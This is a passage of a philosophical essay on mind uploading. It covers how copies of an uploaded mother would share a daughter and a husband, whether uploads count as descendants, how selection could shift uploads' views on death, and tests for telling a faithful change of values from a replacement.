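| Promises | All remember making them | Both remember hearing them | Both remember making them | Both remember making them |
| Legal role | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Stays with biological Mara |

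### Six mothers and a nine-year-old

Suppose an operator copies Mara's upload five times, so that six Maras now remember raising her daughter. The girl is nine and still biological. Outside school, sleep and time with friends, she has about 30 hours a week for her mother. Each of the six still wants all 30, but if they share the time equally, each gets five hours.

The girl still has 30 hours with someone who loves her, but each Mara has lost five-sixths of her time with the girl. If they took turns by the week instead, each would see the girl for eight or nine weeks a year, slightly more than a divorced parent who has a child every other weekend. But after each turn, a Mara would be away for five weeks. She might come back to find that the girl had learned to dive, or had fallen out with her best friend and that another Mara had comforted her.

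All six copies of Mara want the same girl to be happy and do well at school. They disagree only about who should be with her, because Mara wanted to be the girl's mother herself. If she had only wanted the girl to have a good mother, five of the copies could leave and be satisfied.

A judge who followed Kennard would ask which arrangement was best for the girl. The judge would probably favour whichever Mara had looked after her since the copying, because that Mara would know her best. Mara would therefore be wise to decide which of the six will look after the girl for the first months before the operator makes any copies, while she is the only one deciding. If the six decide afterwards, the Mara who happens to have the lightest job could become the only mother the girl really knows. California might also let several of them be her legal parents. Since 2014 its courts have been able to recognise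 more than two parents when recognising only two would harm the child.

### Two daughters

Now suppose there is one Mara, and an operator uploads her daughter and copies the upload. Each daughter remembers Mara and wants 30 hours a week with her. If Mara still has only 30 hours, she can give each girl 15. Mara could copy herself so that each girl had a full-time mother, but then neither Mara would be bringing up both girls.

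If n daughters each have 30 hours to divide equally among m mothers, each mother gets 30n/m hours. Six mothers with one daughter get five hours each, while equal numbers of mothers and daughters give each mother 30. Operators could keep everyone's hours the same by always copying a mother and daughter together, much as Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams. That solves the problem of time, but it leaves each Mara with a daughter she is raising and another she remembers equally well. If the other girl fell ill the day after the copying, Mara would probably be as frightened as if her own daughter were ill. Ten years later, the other girl might seem more like a niece whose early childhood Mara remembered well.

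By then, each mother would use "my daughter" to mean her own girl, and the two mothers could become rivals. If a scholarship had one place left, each would write a letter recommending her own girl, and both letters would describe the same child learning to read.

### A second husband

Daniel has himself copied so that he can take a second job, and that evening both Daniels come home to the virtual flat. The copy also remembers proposing to Mara, and the wedding doesn't give the original Daniel a stronger claim to be her husband. Mara can't choose between them by asking which one loves her, because both do.

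They could all live together if they wanted to and the law allowed it, but Mara agreed to marry one man, and neither Daniel can require her to accept two. It would have been better to settle this before Daniel was copied. If he and Mara had agreed that whoever woke on the second machine would be single, the copy would remember accepting those terms. He couldn't easily complain that they were unfair, since Daniel had no reason to favour one machine over the other. But the agreement wouldn't make him any less lonely, because he would have lost his wife while she was still alive and happily married to someone exactly like him.

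Hanson expects uploads to keep wanting long-term partners. He suggests that having only one member of each clan in any social setting would avoid complicated relationships. That would work well for dinner parties, but it is harder to apply to a home that two copies of the same man both remember furnishing.

### Biological Mara at home

After a nondestructive scan, the girl's biological mother is still at home. She has the legal role and most of the girl's time, and she can go to her daughter's wedding in person, as she promised. The upload remembers everything up to the scan, and it might become something like an aunt who knows the girl's everyday likes and dislikes in detail.

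If biological Mara died four years later, the upload could probably take over her role as the girl's mother better than anyone else, but the girl would have spent those four years with biological Mara and not with the upload. She might be glad to hear her mother's voice and still be angry with anyone who behaved as though nobody had died. She is entitled to grieve for the mother she has lost, even if the upload is sure that it is Mara.

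### How much biological ties matter

Philosophers disagree about whether descent matters apart from the care that usually goes with it. David Velleman argued in "Family History" (2005) that people learn who they are partly by seeing themselves in their relatives. A shy boy may understand himself better after watching his father handle the same shyness at a party. Velleman thought a donor's medical file couldn't replace this kind of resemblance, because it is too hard to describe. He concluded that it is wrong to conceive a child with an anonymous donor's egg or sperm, because this deliberately deprives the child of the chance to know a biological parent. He didn't object to adoption, which helps a child who already exists and needs a home.

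Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who had adopted two children, replied in 2009. She agreed that people need some way to understand themselves, but argued that people who aren't their relatives can provide it, as when a shy boy learns from a shy teacher. She thought many adopted people feel incomplete because their society treats the biological family as the natural one and every other kind as a poor imitation. If so, advice like Velleman's would help cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

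It is hard to test whether Velleman or Haslanger is right. Many people conceived through anonymous donation search for their donors, which supports Velleman, but nearly all of these people grew up in the kind of society that Haslanger criticises. She makes a good case that children can do well without biological relatives, but Mara's daughter might still lose something if she never met anyone who laughed the way she does.

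Velleman's reason for caring about biological ties applies surprisingly well to uploads. A faithful emulation of Mara would have her temper and sense of humour, and the girl could learn about herself by watching the emulation. But she could learn the same things from any of the six Maras, and a copy of the girl would resemble her more closely than a mother could. His argument gives her a reason to know at least one of the Maras, but it doesn't help her choose which one should bring her up. To decide that, she would do better to consider who has been looking after her.

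### Siblings, selves or something else

Mara's copies also have to work out what they are to one another. Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies in ordinary life. Segal writes in *Twin Mythconceptions* (2017) that many studies have found identical twins to be socially closer than fraternal twins, who share only as many genes as other siblings. In an experiment she reported in 1984, 94% of 34 identical pairs of children finished a puzzle together, compared with 46% of 13 fraternal pairs. In 1999 Segal and Scott Hershberger reported that 59 identical pairs cooperated more than 37 fraternal pairs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray.

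These results may not be due to the twins' genes alone. Identical twins tend to have similar abilities, which makes it easier to work on a puzzle together, and other people often treat them more alike. Twins are also a limited guide to copies, because they have been separate people with their own belongings for as long as they can remember, while Mara's copies remember being one person with one set of belongings until last Tuesday.

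In a variation on the prisoner's dilemma, much depends on what Mara takes her copy to be. Suppose she and one copy have 30 days' leave between them. If both accept an even split, each gets 15. If only one secretly claims all the leave, she gets 25 and the other gets none, because the employer keeps five days as a penalty. If both claim it, each gets five. In the first hour after copying, the two are so alike that they will almost certainly make the same choice. Even a selfish Mara should then accept the split, because she can expect 15 days if she does and five if she doesn't. Oesterheld makes the general point that such correlations are strongest between copies who shared all their experiences until recently.

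Now suppose she learns that her copy has already signed for an even split and can't change her mind. She can no longer infer anything about her copy's choice from her own, and she would get ten more days by cheating. If she values her copy's days half as much as her own, as a fond sister might, sharing is worth 22.5 days to her (15 + 7.5), so she cheats and takes 25. If she values them equally, sharing is worth 30, so she signs. She will share only if she values a day of her copy's leave at more than two-thirds of a day of her own. So she could trust her copy completely while they were making the same choice, and still find out an hour later that she values her copy's interests less than her own, as she would a sister's.

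Hanson is more optimistic about such trust. He expects uploads to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, which would let clans borrow money and negotiate with employers as single units. Oesterheld adds that uploads might come to see the clan, rather than its members, as what matters morally, much as some people care more about preserving a species than about the animals in it. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on a similar idea, also expects deep loyalty within clans, but includes a fictional woman whose clones betray one another as an example of how this could go wrong.

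No one has observed a clan, so Hanson's prediction rests on analogy and economic theory. Some of the details suggest that clan loyalty would need careful management. He says that clans would try to keep their members from arguing or competing, and that avoiding direct meetings would help members bond. In *Help Me Imagine*, he asks readers how they would feel about 100 copies of their whole community, made five years ago with the same people, jobs and homes. He suggests that readers might want nothing to do with the copies.

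Siblings can be close partly because each has a separate life. Mara's copies would start with one life between them, remembering the same job, husband and daughter. They would probably get along most easily where there is enough for everyone, such as at work, where an employer can create another job, and least easily at home, where there is only one nine-year-old. Neither "sister" nor "self" describes this relationship very well. The copies would know each other better than sisters do, but they would have more to fight over.

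### Whether uploads are descendants

Family also includes descendants. Hanson tells his readers that his book is about the lives of their descendants, by which he mostly means uploads. His colleague Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that "my 'descendants' are the biological humans," and he believed almost everyone else would see it the same way. Caplan complained that Hanson had written hardly anything about these humans, even though they would become extremely rich in Hanson's scenario.

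Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that this was a complaint about language and emphasis, and that very little would happen to biological humans in such a short period, but he didn't defend his use of "descendants". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he traced the objection to Caplan's belief that robots can't be conscious. Caplan partly confirmed this in his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), where he said Hanson's focus would make sense only if uploads were literally conscious.

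Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about how bad it would be to lose the biological humans. Caplan's Econlib post (2016) gives Hanson's ratings of several futures, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of uploads. If biological humans died out a year after that, his rating would drop to 4.9. Caplan thought their extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that no number of uploads could make up for it. Hanson answered that losing 0.1 is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a huge amount. That is true, but on his scale reaching the age of uploads adds 3 points, 30 times what he would subtract for the death of every biological human.

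Hanson later made a fuller argument about artificial minds in general in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of her shape her own behaviour and that of her descendants. He says most of these have been cultural, rather than in DNA, for at least the last ten thousand years. People are giving AIs human habits and values, such as laughter, love and law, so he concludes that AIs will be "literally our descendants". He adds that natural selection favours people who favour their descendants, however strange those descendants may be.

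This definition is too broad to be about family. A stranger's child who grew up with the same songs and laws as Mara would be her descendant, perhaps more so than a daughter who rejected them all. Hanson may be right that people should welcome minds that carry on their culture, but people can welcome such minds without treating them as their children. Appealing to natural selection doesn't help either, because people needn't value what selection favours.

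Caplan is closer to how people ordinarily use the word "descendant". A thousand copies of Mara wouldn't give her a single grandchild, even if all of them were conscious. But if only biological humans can be descendants, Mara's daughter stops being one on the day she uploads, although she still remembers her mother sitting up with her when she was ill. Caplan could say that the real daughter died in the scanner and that a program now has her memories. If he is wrong about that, he would be telling Mara to disown her real daughter.

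## Would uploads change their minds, or would some minds be copied more?

Hanson and Caplan may never persuade each other about who counts as a descendant, but most uploads could end up on one side anyway. Suppose a pollster asks the uploads in Mara's city whether a copy dies when an operator ends it after a day's work. In the first year 10% say no, and ten years later 99% do. Mara's neighbours may have thought about it and changed their minds. Or they may all have kept their views while operators made a great many copies of the 10%, which biologists would call selection.

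### Ten rounds of copying

Suppose ten of the first 100 uploads accept short-lived copies and the other 90, including Mara, don't. Employers prefer the willing ones, so in each round an operator makes one permanent copy of each willing upload and leaves the rest alone. After one round there are 20 willing uploads. After ten there are 10,240, and the 90 unwilling ones are less than 1% of the city, although none of them has changed her mind.

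The result is the same if operators copy everyone, as long as the willing group grows twice as fast. If p is the share who are willing at the start, a is how many times faster they multiply in each round, and n is the number of rounds, their final share is

p·a<sup>n</sup> / (p·a<sup>n</sup> + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, the outcome depends heavily on a:

| Copying advantage (a) | Willing share after 10 rounds | Rounds to a majority | Rounds to 99% |
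|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 11% | 221 | 683 |
| 1.1 | 22% | 24 | 72 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | 99% | 4 | 10 |

The starting share matters less. *Book Review* raises the concern that an economy could ignore the moral horror of 99% of people by copying the 1% who don't share it. With an advantage of 2, that 1% would grow to 91% of the population after ten rounds. But at least one of the people scanned has to be willing. If operators scanned ten people at random from a population in which 10% were willing, there would be a 35% chance that none of them would be willing.

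*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how one mind could come to be copied much more than others. In its example, an uploaded contract lawyer keeps agreeing to be copied while wages are above the lowest she would accept. Wages fall towards that level, many other lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of her become a large fraction of all contract lawyers. Hanson expects the same process to favour a relaxed view of death. Some copies would be gambles, likely to run out of money and lose their hardware, but occasionally very profitable. Uploads who thought of that ending as like forgetting a party would take gambles that those who dreaded it would refuse.

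Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that people work much better when they are rested and interested. An operator could save a worker at her sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the employer would lose whatever they learned. In a fiercely competitive market, that saving could easily produce a copying advantage. Shulman thinks even a modest gain in productivity would let uploads willing to work this way outbid the others for computers. Mara and the other 89 might then be unable to pay for their hardware.

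Uploads changing their minds could produce the same poll result. If 36% of the remaining unwilling uploads did so in every round, 99% would be willing after ten rounds without any copying. Hanson expects uploads to want reliable records of their copying history. With those records, the pollster could find out whether uploads had changed their minds or willing ones had been copied more, by tracing each willing upload back to a scan, starting an early backup and asking it the same question.

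The two processes are harder to tell apart within one person. Mara might be willing to make a short-lived copy after a good night's sleep and refuse after an argument with Daniel. If an operator saves her every morning and copies only the most agreeable version, the city could fill with uploads who remember being Mara and agree to make short-lived copies. The operator would have produced this agreement by selecting her mood, without persuading her of anything.

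### What Oesterheld predicts

Oesterheld lists ways in which uploads' values might come to differ from those of people today, drawing mostly on Hanson. The changes most relevant to death, bodies and family would come about in different ways, and only some of them need the competitive, lightly regulated economy that Hanson assumes:

| Uploads would … | What would bring it about | Needs Hanson's economy? |
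|---|---|---|
| Accept short-lived copies | Selection | Yes |
| Find a life with little leisure worth living | Selection | Yes |
| Treat the clan as what matters morally | Selection, then habit or argument | Yes |
| Rarely resent having been made | Reduction of dissonance | No, but they need a right to refuse copying |
| Care more about animals | Reduction of dissonance | No |
| Care less about others' suffering | Habit, since they seldom suffer | Mostly not |
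| Feel more compassion for outsiders | Habit, since few have children | Partly |
| See consciousness as a matter of degree | Habit, perhaps argument | No |
| Stop caring whether a mind is biological | Habit, self-interest or argument | No |

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict with their behavior. Someone who eats meat can reduce it by caring less about animals, and Oesterheld reasons that uploads, who don't need meat, won't have that motive. Dissonance may also explain his prediction about resentment, since a copy remembers agreeing to the copying and can't easily blame anyone else for its existence.

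Oesterheld bases his prediction about outsiders on a 2014 paper by Michael Gilead and Nira Liberman, who found that reminders of caring for children made people more biased against threatening outsiders. He infers that childless uploads might be kinder to strangers. But he also expects them to be less concerned about suffering because they experience so little of it, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger. He warns that his arguments should shift probabilities by a few percentage points at most.

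Very little on the list would happen because a good argument persuaded someone. An upload might read Parfit and decide she had been wrong to dread the end of a copy, but none of the predictions depends on this.

Revision and selection can also work together. A mailing-list post, *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, suggests that people who can edit themselves will first replace what they want with what they wish they wanted. Because they have only a vague idea of what that is, their values will become more varied, giving selection more differences to act on. Selection would first weed out minds that change their values at random. Hanson instead expects selection to come first, with copying quickly favouring the few people with the most extreme values. After that, the population's values could change only as fast as individuals' own values drifted.

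### Would the clan replace the individual?

Oesterheld's most radical prediction is that uploads might come to care morally about clans rather than individual copies, as some people do about species. He assumes strong competition and a human nature flexible enough to adapt to it. Uploads would probably still want at least one of their copies to survive, but they wouldn't much mind losing a particular one.

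The part about short-lived copies is plausible if the competition is as strong as he supposes. The conclusion about morality is much weaker, because selection depends on what uploads agree to do and not on their reasons. Shulman points out that many combinations of values and beliefs would make someone willing to be a short-lived copy. One upload might share Parfit's view of survival. Another might think that the copy really dies and be ready to die for the others, and she could still care about individuals. An employer who needs the accounts done would copy either of them, so a city of willing uploads could still be horrified when an operator deleted someone against her will.

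The comparison with species has a similar weakness. A ranger who shoots deer to save a forest would never shoot hikers to save it, because she thinks each person matters individually. For the comparison to hold, uploads would have to come to see their copies as more like the deer than the hikers, even though the copies could talk and might object.

Shulman expects the competition to produce groups of related uploads he calls superorganisms, whose members are each ready to be sacrificed for shared aims. A superorganism could keep those aims stable by replacing every member with a fresh copy of the same saved state before its views drifted. Members would then almost never revise their values, because none would run long enough to reconsider them. In his example, a country can destroy a rival by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. People who care about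 their own lives would refuse a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace the members it lost and might attack. If Mara's daughter were still biological and lived in the attacking country, she would have no backup.

Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks property rights and contracts would achieve most of the same gains. An upload could agree before copying that the copy will stop when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This would select for uploads who accept such terms peacefully, but probably far less strongly than it would take to make them devoted to a superorganism. He also doubts that constant replacement would be profitable, because copies who learn different jobs can't easily be merged into one mind, and throwing away what they learn would slow innovation. If he is right, even his own competitive economy may not produce the moral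 view that Oesterheld describes.

That view would also conflict with what Mara cares about most. Her daughter doesn't belong to her clan, because she isn't a copy of Mara. If Mara cared only about her clan, she would put a stranger who shared her memories up to last year before the girl she had raised. Hanson suggests that the desire for children may be the hardest value to change in uploads, even though children would be a poor investment in the economy he describes.

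### Mandik on believing in survival

Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, applies selection to the belief that people survive uploading. He thinks the philosophical arguments for and against survival are about equally good, so he asks which belief would last longer. He compares a woman who thinks backups preserve her with Bob, who thinks they don't. She stores backups in several places. After an accident, someone starts one, and the restored woman has the same belief and makes more backups. Bob makes none, so one accident can destroy both him and his opinion. Her belief spreads even if each restored woman is a different person.

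Mandik doesn't want to assume that uploads have minds, so he calls what they inherit "quasi-beliefs". A quasi-belief is whatever plays the same causal role in the upload as the belief played in the human, such as making the person say "I'll survive" and pay for backups. Quasi-beliefs could spread even in a city where nobody was conscious.

People also differ in how much they think a backup must preserve. Mandik calls someone more "metaphysically daring" the less she requires before betting that she will survive. He cites one estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> bits for a human brain and another of 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits for a file of someone's mannerisms, memories and values. A person satisfied with the file could store 125 backups in the space a stricter person would need for one.

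Selection would therefore favour less and less demanding views of survival, even when the file left out something essential. A city might eventually consist entirely of programs like the diary model of Mara, each sure that it was the person who had kept the diary.

Mandik takes his main illustration from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997). Radiation is about to kill everything living on Earth, and software people offer to upload the biological humans. The humans refuse because they don't think they would survive the procedure, and the radiation kills them. The software people's view prevails because those who rejected it are dead, even though no one was convinced.

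### Why the majority proves so little

A finding supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Uploads who believe that backups preserve people will make more backups and become the majority, whether backups preserve people or only make replicas. So a pollster who finds that 99% of uploads hold this belief has learned something about copying, but not whether backups preserve people. Similarly, if a newspaper's dissatisfied readers cancel, the remaining subscribers will be satisfied however good or bad the paper is.

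The 10,240 willing uploads in the model also hold only ten people's original opinions, each copied 1,024 times. If thousands of uploads had instead heard the arguments separately and changed their minds, their agreement would be some evidence for their view, as long as good arguments persuaded them more often than bad ones. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people can talk themselves into liking what they can't avoid.

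Even if the majority were right that ending a short-lived copy harms nobody, it wouldn't follow that Mara's fear of death had been about her clan all along. Jackman's temporal externalism counts only changes in usage that come from learning something, and nobody learns anything just because operators copy willing minds more often.

Mandik asks whether it could be reasonable to value the success of one's uploads, but doesn't claim that their success makes the belief true. He compares valuing it with caring about adopted children, one's species or the future of one's work. These comparisons make the hope understandable. But a father who wants his adopted son to thrive after his own death doesn't expect to be there himself, whereas Bob's doubt was about whether he would be there.

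### Replies

One reply is that human values arose by selection too. Hanson argues that people want health, comfort and friendship because those wants helped their ancestors multiply. If selection discredits the uploads' calm about death, it should also discredit Mara's fear of it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the popularity of the fear as evidence that death is bad. Almost everyone would fear death whether or not it was bad, because people who didn't fear it would have left fewer children. But where a value came from doesn't show that Mara should give it up. *Book Review* argues that people can admit human values in general are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them.

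Another reply is that governments could regulate copying. A rule that gave every upload the same number of copies would reduce the advantage to 1, and the willing would stay at 10%. A tax that only lowered it from 2 to 1.1 would mostly delay the change. If each round took a month, the willing would reach 99% in six years instead of ten months. Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does. Hanson answers that people might copy in secret or in other countries, and he prefers taxes to bans. Shulman adds that a country with strict rules could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, and he thinks lasting control would need something close to a world government.

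Selection would also be weak if only a small group of uploads existed and nobody competed to copy them. Shulman suggests choosing the first uploads carefully and testing their characters. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon warns that emulation isn't a stable resting point, so such a group might not stay small for long.

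Whoever chose which people to scan would also be choosing the uploads' opinions. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports Caplan's argument that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. Caplan (2016) expects most uploads to be "effectively slaves with little human personality", but Hanson could find no support for this in the research on slavery. Caplan may be too pessimistic, but he is right that choosing people carefully is a form of selection. If a committee scanned only people who already accepted short-lived copies, every upload would accept them before any upload was copied.

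### Without Hanson's economy

If copying is expensive, or laws keep wages well above the cost of hardware, uploads who refuse to make short-lived copies can still earn a living. That removes most of the support for the predictions about short-lived copies and clans, and for Hanson's forecast that poverty will push uploads back towards the values of farming societies, such as self-sacrifice, religion and respect for hierarchy. Uploads would still have no reason to farm animals, and they would still know other minds that ran at different speeds.

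Mandik's argument rests on much weaker assumptions than Hanson's economy does. Suppose the law allows each upload only one running version, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed every year. Of the first 100 uploads, ten believe in backups and are always restored from them, while the other 90 refuse to keep any. After 1,000 years the believers are 23% of those still running, and after 5,000 years they are 94%.

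## How can a faithful reinterpretation be told from a replacement?

Records of copying can show that an upload changed her mind rather than just being outnumbered by willing uploads. But they can't show whether she applied an old value to new circumstances or acquired a different value with the same name.

Suppose Mara has changed her mind about short-lived copies. In her first month as an upload, she had a copy made one morning to do her accounts. That afternoon she rang the operator in tears and paid to keep it running. Two years later she has a copy made most weekdays, and she no longer minds when the operator ends it after its day's work. She tells Daniel that nobody dies and that there is just a day she doesn't remember.

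She may have realised that she feared death because it would take her from her daughter, which a copy's ending doesn't do. Or she may have stopped caring about something that used to horrify her. Six tests could help tell which happened, but they give different answers.

### Asking the original

The biological Mara seems the obvious person to consult, because the value was hers and nothing that happened after the scan could have influenced her. In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows he may become less idealistic, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife revokes it. He makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound to the young man and believe that the older one can't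 release her from the promise. If Mara told Daniel before the scan never to let anyone end a copy of her, he has a similar reason to object now.

But people can refuse in advance something that would serve their values. A patient in 1900 who wanted to live might have refused any operation that stopped her heart, because she thought a stopped heart meant death. Such an operation might have saved her.

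The original's horror also can't settle whether a change is for the worse. Arbital considers letting one person see the results of a method for working out what people value, and rejecting the method if she recoils. It raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that thought so little of a glorious death in battle. They would have been right that one of their values had gone, but few people today want it back.

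Mara may also have been in no position to answer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. She imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires love their new lives, but the person can't know what it is like until they become one, and by then they will have a vampire's tastes. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. People usually make big decisions by imagining what each outcome would be like for them, and in these cases they can't. Waking up as software beside a copy of oneself would surely be such an experience, so the biological Mara's horror and her consent would both be partly guesses.

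Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in 2015 that people can have good evidence about how valuable an outcome would be without knowing what it is like. For example, people can know that they should avoid losing a foot without having lost one. Mara could have asked people who were already uploads. Paul answers that someone who relies entirely on such reports is no longer choosing by her own sense of what her life would be. Mara would also have heard only from surviving copies, because those that ended can't report.

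The reply still preserves part of the test, because Mara could say which causes of a change she would trust even though she couldn't foresee how she would feel in two years. She might accept a calmer view that came from long conversations with her copies and reject one that came from a pay cut.

### Asking the upload

The upload knows things her original didn't. She has lived with copies for two years, while her original never met one, so it would be odd to say that her original understood them better. If the upload has thought about her change of mind and accepts it, her acceptance deserves some weight.

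A mind's later comfort with a change is weak evidence on its own, because a mind that has lost a value can be as comfortable as one that has kept it. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that "I'll be glad I did it" is often a poor reason for doing something. A girl who has a baby at 14 will probably love the child and be glad it exists, although she had good reason to wait. Mara loves the afternoons she spends with her daughter while a copy works, so she will be glad she stopped minding, even if she was right to mind.

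### Has she changed the subject?

Mara still dreads what she calls death, but she no longer applies the word to her copies, so she may mean something different by it. P. F. Strawson raised this kind of objection in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with more exact ones. Strawson said that this was not to solve a philosophical problem "but to change the subject". *The Old Problem Problem* says that no one has given him a fully satisfactory answer in the sixty years since.

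Herman Cappelen answers that a topic is broader than a word's exact meaning. In *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, McPherson and Plunkett (2021) say one sign that a topic has survived is that people can still naturally use the word to report what earlier speakers believed. Mara's new use of "death" easily passes this test, because her daughter can say without confusing anyone that Mum used to think ending a copy was death and now thinks it isn't. But an employer who put "nobody dies here" on a recruiting poster would pass too. Sundell (2020) argues in *Changing the Subject* that Cappelen defeats the version of Strawson's objection that rests on such everyday judgements, but not another version.

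Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, looks instead at what a concept is for. Scientists have set the length of the metre at least six times since 1798, using different devices and sometimes changing it slightly. She thinks it is reasonable to say they kept the concept, because they wanted a stable, precise and useful unit and the revisions gave them a better one. She makes a similar case for marriage. When people began to count same-sex couples as married, the larger group of married couples took on the role that the smaller group had played in how society organises intimacy and the care of children.

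By this standard, Mara's concept of death still serves much of its old purpose. She uses it to decide what her backups should protect against, and her family uses it to know when to grieve. When a copy that her daughter never met ends, nobody is left waiting for her to come home.

Cappelen doubts that concepts have purposes definite enough to show whether a reinterpretation is faithful. He says the word "salmon" is useful for talking about salmon, but there is no limit to what else people can do with it. Amie Thomasson replies that one odd use doesn't give a thing a new function, just as a screwdriver doesn't become a tin opener because someone once opened a paint tin with it. Haslanger prefers to say that a thing has a function within a system. Bees are pollinators in a system for growing corn and producers in a system for making honey. Which system matters depends on what someone wants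 to explain.

That makes the test easy to manipulate. A company's payroll clerks use "death" to decide when to stop paying someone, and Mara's new usage suits that purpose perfectly. In her own life, she used the concept to mark what she would give almost anything to avoid. McPherson and Plunkett count being able to keep talking about what mattered in the old use as one of several kinds of continuity, and they let the interests of the people in a conversation determine how much each kind matters. Mara and her employer could therefore reach opposite verdicts, each correct in its own conversation.

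Belleri (2021) finds the appeals to topic and to function both inadequate, and suggests that an inquiry can start by either allowing or ruling out changes of meaning. Mara could have made this choice before the scan by saying whether her uploads were allowed to revise her idea of death.

Swapping their roles would reveal more about what mattered to her. Suppose the operator tells Mara at four o'clock that today the copy will carry on and she will end. The two have lived apart only since nine, so she would lose no more than her copies usually do. If she is unconcerned, she has applied her new idea of death to herself. If she is terrified, her fear of her own death has hardly changed, and she has only stopped feeling it for her copies.

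### Reasons or pressure

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it shifts to fit what a person can get, through a process she doesn't notice or control. He contrasts this with deliberate attempts to reshape one's desires, such as a Stoic might make.

Mara is in much the same position as the fox. At $100 a year each, the illustrative rent in *Book Review*, keeping two years of weekday copies running would cost her about $50,000 a year. She can't pay that, and she would lose her job if she stopped using copies. Minding every evening would be miserable, so she had a motive to stop minding, whether or not she had a good reason. Elster also observed that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do, while people usually keep what they have learned from experience.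 If Mara inherited enough to cover the rent and began to keep her copies, her earlier calm would probably have been sour grapes.

This is the best test for detecting an employer's influence, but it shows whether a change was Mara's own, not whether it kept her value. A hunter who gives up hunting after reading about animal pain has changed for good reasons, but he has abandoned his love of hunting rather than discovered what it was really about. Pressure can also lead to discoveries, as when a man loses his job and realises within weeks that he misses only his colleagues' company. Reasons and pressure are also often mixed. Doctors, for example, adopted brain death partly to settle a controversy over transplants.

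### If she had always known

Yudkowsky's test is to ask what someone would think if she had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had suggested that she panic about them. This removes the effect of shock. Someone hearing about general anaesthesia for the first time might think of it as a small death, but most people who grow up knowing about it don't. A girl who grew up among uploads might be equally untroubled by the ending of a day-old copy, so Mara's calm would probably pass the test.

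It passes too easily, because nobody forms values from facts alone. A planter's son could know exactly how slaves lived and never be troubled by it, because nobody around him was. False beliefs can also lead people to values worth keeping. Arbital points out that Christian theology helped produce opposition to slavery, and suggests that people may have come to believe in equal rights partly through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God had created all souls equal. If Mara's horror at ending anyone came from her grandmother's talk of souls, she might never have felt it had she not believed in souls, but she would still have to decide whether to keep it.

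### A different order of events

Mara could also ask whether she would have reached the same view by another route. The islanders never noticed that what they called an aeroplane depended on whether they first saw it in the air or on the ground. Suppose that after her tearful phone call the operator suggested copies that ran for ten minutes, then an hour, then a morning, each step only slightly worse than the one before. If she had instead met a copy that begged her at ten to five for another day, she might still mind now.

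Mara's experience is also one-sided, and she can't correct that by rearranging it. She remembers only copyings after which she carried on, because each copy's memories of the afternoon ended with it. The operator could let a copy spend the afternoon expecting to end and then keep it running. That copy would remember the same life as Mara, plus one experience she lacks. If such copies usually mind and Mara doesn't, her calm depends on which machine she woke up on.

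A view may depend on the order in which things happen without being mistaken. If a dog bites a girl before she has ever stroked one, she may fear dogs for life, but that doesn't show that other people are wrong to like them. Even if a view would survive any change of order, it may still be a replacement. A drug that abolished the fear of death would make Mara calm whatever order things happened in, but nobody would say it had helped her understand what she feared.

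### Two histories

Two very different histories could have led Mara to her present view, and she would say the same things today after either one. In the first, she didn't need the copies' work and was only curious about them. She had tea with 30 of them, offered each another year of running time, and stopped worrying when 28 turned her down. In the second, her employer cut the running time of anyone who refused to use copies. She gave in during her third month, hated it for half a year, and then stopped noticing.

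| Test | Convinced by her copies | Worn down by her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the original have agreed? | No | No |
| Does the upload accept it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does "death" keep its old purpose? | Mostly | Mostly |
| Do reasons explain the change? | Yes | No |
| Would she think so if she had always known? | Probably | Probably |
| Would another order have led here? | Probably | Doubtful |

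The two histories differ only in Mara's reasons and the order of events, so an interviewer who asked only about her present opinions would miss the difference. The upload disagrees with the original in both, so it helps to ask why the original objected. Suppose she refused because she imagined each copy spending its last hour in terror. The Mara who had tea with her copies can answer this objection, because she has learned that most of them weren't terrified. The Mara whose employer wore her down can't answer it, although it no longer bothers her.

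Even the convinced Mara may have replaced her old value. All 28 copies came from one woman, so their agreement counts for less than that of 28 strangers. And if she originally dreaded the end of her experience, the copies have shown her only that she could face it calmly. She would then have given up an old value for respectable reasons, as the hunter did.

### How illness changes people's answers

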